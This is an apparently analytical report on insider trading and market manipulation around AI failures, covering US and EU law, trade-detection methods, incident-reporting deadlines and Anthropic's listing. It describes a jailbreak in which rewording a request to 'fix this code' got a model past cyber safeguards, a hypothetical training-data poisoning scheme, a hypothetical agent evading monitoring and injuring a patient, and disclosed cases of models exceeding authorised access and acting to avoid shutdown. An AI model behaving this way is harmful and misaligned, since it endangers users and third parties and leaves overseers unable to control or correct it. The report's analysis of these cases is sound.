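Now suppose the researcher made 2,000 attempts, got one harmful answer and published it without saying how many attempts it took. In the United States, the case would depend on whether that omission made the published words misleading. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that Rule 10b-5's provision on statements prohibits half-truths but not pure silence. Writing only "The model gave this answer" is therefore a half-truth if readers would take it to mean that the answer came easily. A transcript without any comment would be harder to prosecute, because the SEC would have to show what the transcript implied.

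The missing number must also matter to investors. It might not if the answer contained working instructions for a weapon, since a criminal can keep trying. If the answer was merely rude, the number is most of what investors need to know. The SEC would also have to show that the researcher acted intentionally or recklessly. An earlier draft that included the number would be strong evidence of that, much like the drafts of Left's report on Cronos.

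In Europe, researchers can be liable if they ought to have known the report was misleading. A careless researcher who honestly believed the number of attempts was unimportant could therefore be liable there, but probably not in the United States.

### A campaign against a company before its listing

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised a public statement against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says Anthropic has used its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees, weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

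*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports CAIS's reasons: Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage despite its own warnings, in February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development, and it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants faster AI development. There were more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

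Anthropic does not appear to have replied to the statement directly. A spokesperson answered the company's safety critics in general terms in Nolan (2026), *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. The spokesperson said that Anthropic had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" and to show that careful development can succeed commercially, and that it remained true to its vision.

There is no evidence that CAIS or any signatory had bet against Anthropic. The timing is easy to explain without a bet, because a record listing attracts attention and the statement is partly about how Anthropic presents itself to investors. The shares rose on their first day, so there is also no sign that the statement lowered the price.

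A campaign group that holds no position in a company's shares can still violate Rule 10b-5. Proskauer's *Section 10(b)’s ‘In Connection With’ Requirement Untethered* (2009) describes a case about the shares of USEC, a uranium company, in which a court held that the speakers did not need to have traded the shares or broken a duty. The court considered, among other things, whether they intended to induce others to trade. The deciding element for a campaign group is therefore whether it knowingly or recklessly published a false fact.

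Calling a company unsafe is an opinion, but whether Anthropic dropped a commitment is a factual question that anyone can check by comparing the old and new versions of its policy. Even if "weakened" is an unfair description of the change, as Anthropic might argue, describing a real event unfairly is not fraud. American law also strongly protects speech on public issues, and the rules don't stop critics from timing their criticism to the week of a listing.

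European law does not require the speaker to trade either, and it can punish someone who did not know a claim was false but should have. But the regulation also requires authorities to consider freedom of expression when they judge journalism and other expression in the media. A speaker loses that protection by profiting from the publication or intending to mislead the market. Having no bet therefore matters more to a campaign group in Europe than in the United States.

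### Evaluators and employees

An outside evaluator tests an unreleased model for a developer and finds that it helps users break into computers. The evaluator expects the developer to delay the release, and buys puts before anyone else hears about the results. Like the first researcher, the evaluator discovered the flaw through their own work. But the evaluator owes the developer a duty of confidence, and that duty decides the case in the United States.

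A case involving a drug trial is a close precedent. Edward Kosinski, a cardiologist, helped run a trial of a company's drug under a confidentiality agreement. After learning of problems in the trial, he sold his shares in the company and later bought puts. The Second Circuit upheld his conviction in 2020. The *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2021) sought Supreme Court review of the ruling that a confidentiality agreement alone creates the necessary duty, and argued that this approach was unconstitutionally vague. The objection has some force when the agreement is a page of standard terms that nobody reads, but it is much weaker for an evaluator who has negotiated access to an unreleased model.

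The duty can exist without a professional relationship or a signed contract. Justia's *United States v. McGee* (2014) describes a man who borrowed $226,000 to help buy shares in a company before news of its sale, and made $292,128. He argued that he owed no fiduciary duty, a formal duty of loyalty, to the person whose confidence he broke. The appeals court in Philadelphia upheld his conviction because the SEC's rule also covers people with a history of sharing confidences. An evaluator with no contract but years of private exchanges with a developer's safety team could owe the same duty.

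The misappropriation theory depends on deceiving the source of the information, so the Supreme Court reasoned in *O'Hagan* that someone who tells the source about a plan to trade does not commit securities fraud under that theory. An evaluator who warned the developer before shorting its shares might therefore escape Rule 10b-5, though the developer could still sue for breach of contract. In Europe the warning would make no difference, because the test results are inside information whether or not the evaluator deceives anyone.

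An employee who shorts the developer's shares and then alters its model is in a worse position. In the United States, the outcome again depends on the duty, which employees owe because of their jobs. This applies whether or not the alteration is sabotage, so an engineer whose manager has told them to switch off a popular feature next week may not short the shares either. American law also bars directors, senior officers and anyone who owns more than 10% of a listed company from shorting its shares at all. European law prohibits the employee's trade too, but doesn't require proof of a duty.

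If the alteration is sabotage, the employee has also committed a computer crime, because permission to work on a system does not include permission to damage it deliberately. Wire fraud may also apply, because the Supreme Court has treated a company's confidential information as its property since 1987. Wire fraud law helps prosecutors when an insider trades something other than shares, as in the case of the Google engineer accused of betting on search rankings.

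### Causing a failure and trading silently

Suppose an outsider puts hundreds of poisoned documents on public websites, expecting a developer to collect them as training data, and buys put options on the developer's shares. Months later the developer's model starts to corrupt customers' files and the shares fall. The outsider has told investors nothing and owes the developer no duty. It is an open question whether this is securities fraud in the United States. The answer depends on whether the outsider has deceived anyone in a way the law recognises.

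The argument that the outsider's trade isn't fraud starts with the statute behind Rule 10b-5, which covers only "manipulative" or "deceptive" conduct. The trial judge in *Dorozhko*, following the Supreme Court, limited manipulation to practices that mislead investors by artificially affecting market activity. The outsider's puts do not fake any activity, and the lower share price is accurate. Section 9(a) does not obviously cover the trade either, because it targets misleading trades and statements. The trade also involves no deception if the outsider has no duty to speak, because under *Chiarella* silence without such a duty is not fraud.

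Prosecutors could answer that no statute defines manipulation, and that the Supreme Court has told judges to read the law flexibly. Economists would call the conduct action-based manipulation, but that label does not determine what the statute covers. A better argument is that the outsider deceived someone by passing off poisoned documents as ordinary text. O'Hagan deceived his law firm and its client, not the people he traded with, so the victim need not be an investor.

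That argument is weakest on the link between the lie and the trade. In *Dorozhko*, the trader allegedly lied to get the information he traded on, whereas the outsider lies to cause the damage and knows about it only because they planned it. A court could treat the poisoning and the puts as one fraudulent scheme, but that would extend the earlier cases.

The nearest precedent is the case of Roger Duronio, whom a jury convicted of securities fraud although he had apparently told investors nothing false. The U.S. Department of Justice described the securities charge as a failed plan to drive down the share price and did not identify a deception. But Duronio had planted malicious code while working for the company, so prosecutors could point to a breach of his duty to his employer. The verdict is therefore much stronger evidence that securities fraud law covers an employee who alters a model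 than that it covers an outsider who does so.

Whether the trade was legal will often matter little in practice, because prosecutors can charge the sabotage itself. An outsider who broke into the developer's data store could go to prison for damaging a computer even if the puts were legal. Prosecutors would have a weaker case if the developer's own software collected the poisoned documents from a public website. The outsider would argue that they never entered or attacked the developer's computers, and no court appears to have decided whether poisoning public text counts as damaging a computer. Wire fraud is also an awkward charge, because the profit came from the people who sold the puts, and the outsider did not lie to them.

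The law on event contracts has a similar gap, because Rule 180.1 also requires fraud or deception. An exchange can ban traders who can influence an event, but it can't imprison them.

European law is clearer because a trader can break it without deceiving anyone. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation counts as insiders people who have inside information through their involvement in crime. The 2003 directive it replaced explained that preparing a crime could itself be a source of inside information if the crime could significantly affect prices. The regulation lets people act on their own decision to trade, but it has no similar exception for a plan to damage the company.

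A European prosecutor would still have to show that the outsider's information was precise. For future events, courts ask whether they had a realistic prospect of happening. Someone who has planted documents without knowing whether any model will learn from them may have little more than a hope that one will. If the outsider later tests the model, sees it corrupt a file and then buys more puts, the information is precise, and those trades are much easier to prosecute.

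## Detecting trades that anticipate a failure

Someone who bets on an AI failure before it becomes public usually leaves a record with a broker or an exchange, but so do the thousands of people who made the same bet for ordinary reasons. Investigators have to connect a particular trade with the failure, and can start from either.

### Starting from the trades or from the event

Exchanges and regulators can run software over the whole market to look for odd trades, such as a new account spending its entire balance on puts just before bad news. Investigators can also start from an event, such as a bus bombing or a model leaking passwords, then list the people who profited and ask each of them why they traded.

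A search of the whole market can turn up misconduct that nobody suspected, but most of its alarms will be false because misconduct is so rare. Suppose a screen flags 80% of misconduct and 1% of innocent cases. If a fraction *p* of all cases is misconduct, then

share of flags that are right = 0.8*p* ÷ (0.8*p* + 0.01 × (1 − *p*))

The table applies the same screen to a whole market, where 1 case in 10,000 is misconduct, and to a set of suspicious incidents, where 1 in 50 is.

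| Cases searched | Misconduct | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 across the market | 100 | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 5,000 suspicious incidents | 100 | 80 | 49 | 62% |

The 1 in 50 figure is an assumption, and it is probably much too high for ordinary AI failures. The AI Incident Database has been adding about 600 incidents a year. If a trader's misconduct caused 1 in 1,000 of them, the screen would wrongly flag about six incidents a year and correctly flag one every two years, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct. Starting from the event therefore helps most when investigators already have some reason to think the failure was deliberate, such as a batch of planted documents. Investigators who start only from suspicious failures will miss sabotage that looks like an accident, so there is still reason to search the whole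 market as well.

### Who can see the records

In the United States, the SEC and the bodies that police the exchanges can search the Consolidated Audit Trail, which tracks every order for listed shares and options from the moment a broker receives it. The trail identifies customers by code, so investigators usually have to ask the broker for a name. Brokers also report large options positions, and they must file a confidential report with the Treasury when they suspect a crime. The CFTC can obtain similar trading records from the exchanges that list event contracts.

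In the EU, investment firms report their trades to a national regulator by the end of the next working day, with identifiers for the buyer and seller. Brokers and trading venues must also report suspicious orders. Anyone whose net short position reaches 0.5% of a company's shares must publish the position, but that rule exempts shares whose main market is outside the EU. The rule would rarely matter for a company as large as Anthropic, since a 0.5% position at a valuation of $1.2 trillion is $6 billion.

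Journalists, academics and AI developers can get total short sales, total options volume and lists of anonymous trades, but they can't look up who made each trade. A developer that suspects sabotage has to persuade a regulator or prosecutor to find out who bought puts on its shares.

Trades abroad take longer to trace because a regulator often needs help from its foreign counterpart. Some platforms fall outside these arrangements, and those that never collected their customers' names cannot provide them. Crypto platforms often record trades on a public ledger that anyone can read within minutes, but the ledger lists wallets and not their owners. The staff of the 9/11 Commission similarly said of offshore companies that investigators could always see a trade in an American market, even if they could not always establish who was behind it.

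### Options before 11 September 2001

On 6 September 2001, the trading volume of put options on United Airlines' parent company was about 25 times that of call options. Four days later, the ratio for American Airlines' parent was about six. The usual ratio is one or less. The hijackers crashed planes from both airlines, and many commentators concluded that somebody had known about the attacks in advance.

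Poteshman (2006), in *Unusual Option Market Activity and the Terrorist Attacks of September 11, 2001*, tested how unusual the trading was. The benchmark was almost 12 years of options trading in the 1,000 largest American companies. Poteshman took the highest value that either airline reached in the last four trading days before the attacks, and compared it both with single days and with the highest day in other four-day periods:

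| Measure | Percentile among single days | Percentile among four-day highs |
|---|---|---|
| Puts relative to calls | 97th | 89th |
| All bets on a fall relative to all bets on a rise | 80th | 49th |
| Put buying above its normal level | 99th | 96th |

The right-hand column is the fairer comparison, because commentators had picked out the most extreme day. By the second measure, the trading was ordinary. Poteshman gave more weight to put buying, the simplest way to profit from the attacks, and concluded that the evidence was consistent with advance knowledge.

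That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. A large company's options reach the 96th percentile in one four-day period out of 25, or two or three times a year. Poteshman used the higher of two airlines' figures, and the chance that at least one would reach that level is about 8% (1 − 0.96²) if the two were independent. Poteshman also describes a false alarm, in which the put-call ratio for American's parent reached 7.74 on 7 November 2001, higher than before the attacks, and one of American's planes crashed in New York three trading days later. Investigators almost ruled out terrorism.

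After the 9/11 attacks, official investigators looked back through earlier trades for anyone who might have anticipated them. The SEC (2004) reports that it examined more than 9.5 million transactions, covering 103 companies and 32 funds and indices. According to the 9/11 Commission's staff, investigators identified accounts that had profited, obtained documents and interviewed traders where necessary. The SEC referred any case of substantial profit to the FBI, a much lower threshold than it normally used.

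A single American investment adviser bought 95% of the United puts on 6 September. Investment Executive reports the commission's finding that this investor had no conceivable ties to al-Qaeda. The same strategy included buying American Airlines shares, which would have been a strange choice for someone who knew about the attacks. The National Security Archive (2010), which obtained the SEC's report, describes a newsletter of 9 September that recommended buying American Airlines puts, and Poteshman's most striking figure came from the next day's trading. The statistics correctly identified unusual buying, but explaining it required knowing why the buyers had made their trades.

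The SEC redacted parts of its report, so outsiders cannot check every explanation. But the commission's staff had access to the investigators and their files, and found no reason to doubt the conclusion. Their account is stronger evidence about these trades than any measure of trading volume.

### Short sales before 7 October 2023

In *Trading on Terror?*, Jackson and Mitts (2023) argued that some traders anticipated Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. Their main evidence was short selling of a New York-listed fund that holds Israeli shares. In September, short sales of the fund averaged 1,581 shares a day, or 17% of volume, according to The Economist's *Who made millions trading the October 7th attacks?* On 2 October, short sales exceeded 200,000 shares and made up about 99% of the off-exchange trading in the data.

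Two trades that afternoon, for 50,733 and 174,869 shares, accounted for nearly all of it. Together they were worth about $12.3 million. The fund fell 7% on the first trading day after the attack and 17% by 27 October, so a trader who stayed short until then would have made roughly $2 million.

Jackson and Mitts ranked 2 October 30th for short volume among 3,570 trading days since 2009, and considered it extremely unlikely that this happened by chance. But a day that extreme comes about twice a year. The chance that at least one falls in the five trading days before a randomly chosen date is

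1 − (1 − 30 ÷ 3,570)⁵ ≈ 4%

This is low enough to justify an inquiry, but it is not adjusted for the other securities and measures Jackson and Mitts examined, each of which gave them another chance to find something odd.

They found a similar peak on 3 April, two days before the date on which Hamas had reportedly first planned to attack, and treat it as corroboration. However, 3 April and 2 October were both the first trading day of a quarter, when many funds adjust their holdings. Axios' *Criticism mounts of professors' controversial Hamas short-selling claims* (2023) reports that short sales also exceeded 90% of volume on 2 October in funds for Canada, Brazil, Norway and several other countries. Quarterly adjustments may not fully explain the Israeli fund's short volume that day, because no other September or October day in the previous five years had come close to it.

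The trades may have been a sale by existing shareholders rather than a bet on a fall. The proportion of the fund's available shares on loan to short sellers jumped when the trades settled, then dropped sharply the next day. Jackson and Mitts infer that the short seller was probably helping existing shareholders sell a large block. Those shareholders might still have had advance knowledge, but they would have avoided a loss instead of profiting from a short position.

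The paper also reported rising short sales in Tel Aviv, including 4.43 million shares of Bank Leumi. Its first version put the profit on that position at 3.2 billion shekels. Tel Aviv quotes share prices in hundredths of a shekel, so the correct figure was about 32 million, according to Globes' *ISA*. The Israel Securities Authority examined trading right after the attack and again when it learned of the study. It found nothing suspicious and said that average short positions in Tel Aviv had fallen before the attack. The exchange knew that the Leumi position was held by an Israeli bank with strict compliance checks, according to L'Orient Today.

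Egan points out in *Israeli regulator says no suspicious trading before October 7* that the Israeli authority did not review the New York fund. The SEC and FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, could find out who placed the two trades, but neither would say whether it was investigating. The Tel Aviv claims are therefore weak, but no one has publicly explained the New York trades.

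### Options before data breaches

Mitts and Talley looked for a pattern across many data breaches. They started with 145 breaches at listed American companies between 2010 and 2015, and kept about 50 for which they had enough options data and suitable comparison companies. They matched the breached companies with others by industry, size and finances, then compared the two groups' put options over the two months before each breach became public.

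The breached companies had about 43% to 112% more outstanding puts (0.36 to 0.75 log points) and about 70% to 260% more trading volume (0.53 to 1.28 log points). A difference of *d* log points means multiplying by e^*d*. Mitts and Talley describe two of their larger estimates as 15% and 79%, but they calculate those figures by dividing one logarithm by another, which does not give a percentage increase.

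Because breached companies might always attract more options trading, Mitts and Talley also compared each company with its own earlier trading. The difference in outstanding puts shrank to between 30% and 38%, and the difference in volume to between 26% and 43%. The volume difference seems to come mostly from falling volume at the comparison companies, so it is weaker evidence that anyone was betting on a breach.

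*Informed Trading Surrounding Data Breaches in Options Markets* (Piccotti and Wang, 2019) found that unusual options trading began about nine months and three months before breaches were announced. The traders were not necessarily hackers. Lin, Sapp and colleagues studied 258 breaches and found that company insiders avoided significant losses by selling shares shortly before the announcement (summarised in freewritings.law, 2018).

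These studies make it plausible that some people trade on breaches in advance, but an average over 50 companies cannot identify any individual trader. They also show how far back an investigator might need to look. If someone planted poisoned documents months before a model was trained on them, a search of trades from the week before the failure could miss the bet.

### Accounts on prediction markets

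Researchers can follow individual accounts on Polymarket because its trades appear on a public ledger. Macey and Enriques describe two studies from 2026 that did so on a large scale. In one, Gómez-Cram and colleagues flagged 967 of about 1.72 million accounts as likely insiders, or about one in 1,800. Many of these accounts appeared days before the event they bet on and stopped trading afterward.

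In a much broader search, Mitts and Ofir flagged 210,718 pairs of a wallet and a market between February 2024 and February 2026. Among the pairs whose markets had settled, 75.03% held the winning side, only slightly more than the 74.35% implied by the prices the traders had paid.

The two groups of trades with the highest suspicion scores made $171.8 million more than their prices implied, while the two lower groups made $52.8 million less. A high score is therefore a reason to investigate, although it may also reflect skill, good public research or luck. Mitts and Ofir say that trading data alone cannot show whether somebody broke a duty.

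People without official powers have spotted several cases. A software engineer publicly identified the bets that led to the Google engineer's case, and an entrepreneur's tool flagged suspicious trades on OpenAI's release of a web browser. Finding a suspicious wallet is easier than identifying its owner and learning where the information came from, for which investigators need records from elsewhere.

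### How investigators joined trades to computer logs

Hackers have often stolen information to trade on it. *Digital Insiders and Informed Trading before Earnings Announcements* (2023) describes a group called FIN4 that took data from more than 100 American companies in 2013 and 2014, targeting executives and lawyers. The case of Vladislav Klyushin shows how investigators can prove a connection between the theft and the trading.

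Klyushin owned M-13, an information technology company in Moscow. Between 2018 and 2020, his group used stolen employee passwords to enter the networks of two American filing agents, which submit companies' financial reports to the SEC. The group read the reports before they were published and traded on them, making about $93 million. A Boston jury convicted Klyushin in February 2023, and a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison. He returned to Russia in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

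Investigators compared the group's brokerage records with the filing agents' logs and found that the group traded companies' shares after an intruder had opened their unpublished reports and before the public knew the results. In October 2018, for example, the intruder viewed Tesla's results, and the group bought Tesla shares before the company announced a surprise profit. Investigators needed both sets of records because the group's remarkable success around earnings announcements could have come from skilled analysis, and the logs didn't show what the intruder wanted the reports for.

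The group also strongly favoured clients of the two filing agents, even though an ordinary investor has no reason to care which firm files a company's paperwork. If those agents had served half of all listed companies, someone who picked 20 companies at random would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance (0.5²⁰) of picking only their clients.

Apple's records helped investigators connect the intruder with Ivan Ermakov, an associate of Klyushin's. Ermakov had received phone app updates through an internet address that the intruder used within minutes to enter one of the agents' networks. Messages between members of the group supplied further evidence.

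The earlier base-rate example shows why a second source is valuable. Suppose that half of the real wrongdoers whom the trading screen flagged also appear in the relevant computer logs, compared with one in 1,000 of the innocent people it flagged. In the search of the whole market, keeping only the flagged people who appear in the logs would leave 40 of the 80 correct flags and about 10 of the 9,999 false ones. The share of correct flags would rise from 0.8% to 80%, but investigators would lose half of the real cases the screen had flagged.

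### What an AI developer could contribute

Klyushin's group stole information, whereas a saboteur would cause the failure, but an AI developer could play the same part in an investigation as the filing agents did. Its records could help to separate the people who found, invented, caused or learned early of a failure:

| Developer's record | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
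| Account and payment details | Which account was using the model when it failed | Whether the account's owner was at the keyboard |
| Prompts and answers | Whether the failure happened, and after how many attempts | Why the user was trying |
| Origins of training data | Where a poisoned document came from and when the developer collected it | Who wrote it |
| Staff access and changes to the model | Who knew of a fault, or altered the model, before the public heard | Whether an employee tipped off a trader |

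A timeline of the failure would let investigators compare these records with the trades. Suppose poisoned documents appear online in March, and the developer trains a model on them in April. The model becomes public on 10 June, first corrupts a customer's file on 12 June and makes the news on 15 June. A researcher who bought puts on 13 June could have found the fault by using the model. Someone who bought them on 2 June could not have done so, because the model was not yet public. That buyer may have had inside information, planted the documents or thought the shares were expensive. If the buyer also controlled the website that hosted the documents, it would be much harder to believe that they bought the puts only because they thought the shares were expensive.

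The developer does not have a record of every conversation. Under some business contracts, it does not keep customers' prompts, and it receives no logs when a model runs from downloaded weights on someone else's computer. A conversation's absence from the records is therefore weak evidence that a critic invented it, unless the developer can show that its records for that period are complete.

Privacy law also limits what a developer may share. European data protection law requires the developer to have a legal basis for handing over personal data and to share only what is necessary for the purpose. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act restricts when some online services may voluntarily give the government the contents of users' messages. One exception allows a service to disclose them to protect its own property. How far the act covers conversations with a chatbot is unsettled.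 People tell chatbots about their health, their families and their legal problems, so a regulator should not receive millions of conversations to find one trader.

In a narrower exchange, the developer could first give the regulator a timeline without names. The regulator would use it to find suspicious trades, then obtain a legal order for records about particular people or accounts. Suppose 40 accounts triggered the failure before it became public, and one in 1,000 of the model's users had bought puts on the developer. The 40 would include an average of 0.04 put buyers by coincidence, so even one match would deserve attention.

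The regulator, not the developer, should do the matching. A developer that could see who had bet against it might use its logs to expose or intimidate a critic, as companies have tried to do by other means. A match does not prove misconduct. A security researcher who tested a model, legally shorted its developer and then published a real flaw would appear in both sets of records. The logs could be that researcher's best defence, because they would confirm that the failure was real and that the published number of attempts was correct.

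## Reporting AI incidents when the reports move prices

Anyone who hears about an AI failure before the public can trade on the news. Rules about who must report a failure, to whom and how quickly therefore determine who can trade early. In June 2026, news of a flaw in one of Anthropic's models reached the White House, and Anthropic had withdrawn two models within about a day.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

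Anthropic released Fable 5, a general-use version of Mythos, on 9 June. Mythos was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic had offered it only to selected organisations. Fable had extra safeguards against use in cyberattacks, but within two days researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way around some of them.

The researchers used a simple method, as Kahn explains in *‘Fix this code’* (2026). They gave Fable some code with known vulnerabilities and asked it to review the code for security issues, but it refused. When they wrote "fix this code" instead, it produced patches, and they turned its output by hand into scripts that tested the patches. A model has to find a flaw before it can patch it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses.

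Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and then told the Treasury secretary. The next day, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get approval before offering Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to anyone abroad or to any foreign national. Anthropic had no good way to check its users' nationality, and the order applied even to its own foreign employees. By about 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone.

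Accounts differ on who heard first. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon promptly notified Anthropic, but Kahn found it unclear when the two companies first discussed the flaw. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. One official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model, but a source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes and no details of the threat. Nearly all these accounts come from unnamed people with a side in the dispute.

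Amazon's motives are hard to judge because it had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and was its supplier, but also competed with it and sold rival models through its cloud service. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes analysts who thought Amazon could benefit when the leading developer stumbled. But Amazon may simply have been alarmed by what its researchers found. The administration had its own conflicts with Anthropic, including a dispute over military use of its models. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, denied that this had influenced the order and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak.

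People disagreed most sharply about how dangerous the flaw was. Anthropic called it narrow and said other models could do the same thing. It asked Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, to review Amazon's report. She concluded that the flaw "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model less useful to people who defend software. About 100 security professionals signed a letter against the restrictions. But an official told Axios that no other model was as capable as Mythos.

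These positions are partly compatible, because Mythos could be unusually dangerous even if this trick revealed little of what it could do. Moussouris said the trick did not unlock the model's ability to combine several flaws into a complete attack. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, so she was not neutral, but she explained her reasoning publicly, and the administration published no comparable technical case. The available evidence therefore favours Anthropic's position on this trick.

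In late June, the government let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and Fortune (2026) reports that the government and Anthropic were discussing a framework for similar cases. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. CyberScoop reports that Fable returned the next day with new safeguards and that Anthropic began routing some cybersecurity questions to a weaker model. Sobhan (2026) adds that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit a new model to vetted partners.

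### Who knows before the public

Anthropic had no listed shares in June, and there is no public evidence that anyone traded on the news. If its shares had been trading, people who knew about the 1 p.m. call would have had three hours to sell them before the market closed. The official letter arrived after 5 p.m. By then, employees at Amazon, Anthropic and several government departments knew at least part of the story, and people at the five other companies may have too.

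These groups know different things, and American law treats them differently:

| Who | What they may learn early | What limits their trading in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | That a model has failed, and how badly | Their duty to their employer |
| Outside evaluators | How an unreleased model performs in tests | Usually a confidentiality agreement |
| Auditors | Whether the developer's accounts or safety procedures are sound | Professional duties, and bans on owning clients' shares for many financial auditors |
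| Customers | That a model has damaged their own work | Often nothing, unless a contract requires secrecy |
| Officials | What the government will do about it | A 2012 law against using official secrets for private profit |

An official's knowledge can be the most valuable to traders. The flaw itself might have had little effect on a listed developer's share price, but an order removing its two best models would matter to investors. In 2022 the US Second Circuit held that a health agency's confidential plans for a regulation were not the agency's property, which made it harder to use wire fraud law against people who trade on such leaks. Prosecutors can still use Rule 10b-5 when an official has broken a duty for personal benefit.

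The 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, shows how information escapes even when a company tries to contain it. Equifax found suspicious activity in its systems on 29 July and announced 40 days later that hackers had taken data about roughly 143 million people. Its shares fell about 14% the next day.

During those 40 days, Equifax needed hundreds of hours of work from people it did not want to tell about the breach. It disguised some of that work as a job for an unnamed client. Sudhakar Reddy Bonthu, a software manager who was building a website for the victims, guessed that the client was Equifax. He spent a little over $2,000 on Equifax put options and made more than $75,000. Jun Ying, the chief information officer of an American division, also worked it out and texted a colleague, "We may be the one breached." He looked up how an earlier breach had affected a competitor's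 share price, then sold his shares for more than $950,000, avoiding a loss of about $117,000. Bonthu received eight months of home confinement, and Ying received four months in prison.

Four other executives had sold shares worth about $1.8 million within days of the discovery. A board committee concluded that none of them had known about the breach. If Equifax had barred all senior staff from trading starting on 29 July, the four would have avoided suspicion, but an unexpected ban would also have signaled to staff that something was wrong. A company can avoid sending that signal by banning trades by default and allowing them only in short, announced periods when no serious incident is open.

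### Reporting deadlines

California's AI law SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report any "critical safety incident". The term covers four kinds of event: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings.

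New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments also gave New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce the detailed rules. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is much shorter than California's.

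The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for developers that sign it. They must send a first report within 2 days if their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They have 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident.

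All of these reports go to officials. Securities law requires companies to inform investors, but its deadlines depend on what the news means for the company. Under an SEC rule from 2023, a listed company must publish a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The attorney general can delay publication to protect national security or public safety. The rule covers unauthorised events that threaten the company's own systems or data, so it does not apply to every AI failure. Nasdaq's rules also require prompt publication of important news, but allow exceptions in unusual circumstances.

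European market law requires a company to publish inside information about itself as soon as possible. This duty covers only companies that have sought or approved trading of their shares in the EU, so it is narrower than the European ban on insider trading. A company may delay publication to protect a legitimate interest if it can keep the information secret. Since June 2026, an amendment has also required that the withheld information not contradict the company's latest public statements on the same subject. A developer that had just described its assistant as safe would therefore find it harder to justify delaying disclosure of a dangerous fault.

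### One incident under all the rules

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 a developer listed in New York and Frankfurt learns that its AI agent evaded monitoring on the developer's own servers. The agent then entered a European hospital's network and switched off equipment, seriously injuring a patient. The agent is no longer running. The developer confirms the same day that its model was responsible, and on Wednesday it decides that the incident is material to investors.

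| Latest date | Rule | Who learns of the incident |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | EU market law | The public, unless the developer can justify a delay |
| Thursday 4 March | New York's RAISE Act | State officials |
| Saturday 6 March | EU code of practice | EU officials |
| Tuesday 9 March | SEC cybersecurity rule | The public |
| Tuesday 16 March | California's SB 53 | State officials |

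If the developer has signed the EU code, the five-day limit applies because the agent broke into the hospital's network. The longer limits for death and harm to health therefore make no difference. If the attack had also caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the first report would be due by Wednesday 3 March.

If the developer delays its European announcement and files every other report at its deadline, officials in New York will learn of the incident five days before investors do, and EU officials three days before. Two full trading days fall between the New York and SEC deadlines. California's officials would get their report a week after the public, when it could still help them prevent a repeat but would be of little use to a trader.

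The order would change if the agent had injured the patient by giving bad medical advice. The SEC's cybersecurity rule probably wouldn't apply, because nothing would have threatened the developer's own systems. If the developer were listed only in New York, it could report to several governments and still argue that Nasdaq's exception let it delay telling investors.

The Fable jailbreak would probably have triggered none of the AI-specific deadlines, even if all the rules had been in force in June. Nobody had died or been injured, and the model hadn't deceived Anthropic. Incident laws mostly cover harm that has already happened, whereas an investor in Anthropic would have cared about what the government was going to do. The most valuable secrets may therefore not be covered by the official reporting system.

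SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, in a provision that Sidley reproduces. But the state may share the reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, and each transfer increases the number of people who know about an incident. From 2027 the state must also publish an annual summary with the names removed, which will help researchers count incidents but will come much too late to close the information gap between officials and investors.

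### What Anthropic has told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders, on 26 October 2026. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

Some reports describe failures that had already happened. Four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also disclosed that its models had behaved in ways that resembled blackmail, including attempts to avoid being shut down.

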